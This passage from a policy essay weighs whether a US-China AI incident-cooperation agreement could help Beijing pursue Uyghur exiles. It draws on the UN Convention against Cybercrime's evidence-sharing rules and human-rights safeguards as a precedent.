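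Beijing also censors without foreign approval. Its rules on political content were in force before Trump and Xi agreed to talk, and Chinese companies would still have to obey them if the talks collapsed. A shared framework could not have caused those rules, just as the ETIM listing did not cause the campaigns of the 1990s. But it could give Beijing more influence over people and companies outside China, and a more respectable way to describe what it does inside China.

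Washington's bargaining position has also changed. In 2001 it wanted China's help in a war, so it had an urgent reason to keep Beijing content. American officials now distrust Chinese claims about technology almost by habit, which should make them slower to accept an accusation against a group of exiles. But scheduled summits with China give them a reason to be accommodating.

Refusing cooperation would not make the exiles in Munich any freer, and it also has drawbacks. Without an incident channel, the hospital in Chengdu might wait longer for help, and Beijing might mistake an accident for an attack.

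### The UN cybercrime convention

The United Nations Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, is in some ways a closer precedent than counterterrorism, because it concerns computers and its drafters argued about whether it should cover political speech. During the negotiations, China proposed making it a crime to spread false information that could cause serious social disorder. Other governments resisted, and the final text left the proposal out. Most of the convention's offences are ones any government would recognise, such as breaking into a computer system, online fraud and the sexual abuse of children.

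Negotiators can therefore keep Beijing's broader categories out of a treaty, which is encouraging for anyone drafting AI risk terms. But the convention's rules on cooperation cover much more than its list of crimes. Governments can ask each other for electronic evidence of any "serious crime", meaning an offence with a maximum sentence of at least four years. Inciting separatism carries up to five years in China, and more for ringleaders, so Beijing could ask for an exile's messages even though the treaty never mentions separatism. Human Rights Watch and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, were among the organisations that warned about how broad these powers are.

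The convention does contain safeguards. It states that nothing in it permits the suppression of human rights, including free expression. A government may also refuse a request if it has substantial grounds for believing that the purpose is to punish someone for their ethnic origin or political opinions, but it is not required to refuse. Germany would probably refuse to hand over a Uyghur's messages, while a government that depended on Chinese loans or shared Beijing's view of separatists could agree.

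China signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025, and the United States did not. The convention sets up a network of contact points that must answer urgent requests at any hour, much as an AI incident channel would. This precedent suggests that a careful definition of an incident would not be enough in the case of the hospital in Chengdu. If the AI agreement also let either side ask for any data "related to" AI security, Beijing could use that clause to ask about the posts from Munich without stretching the definition.
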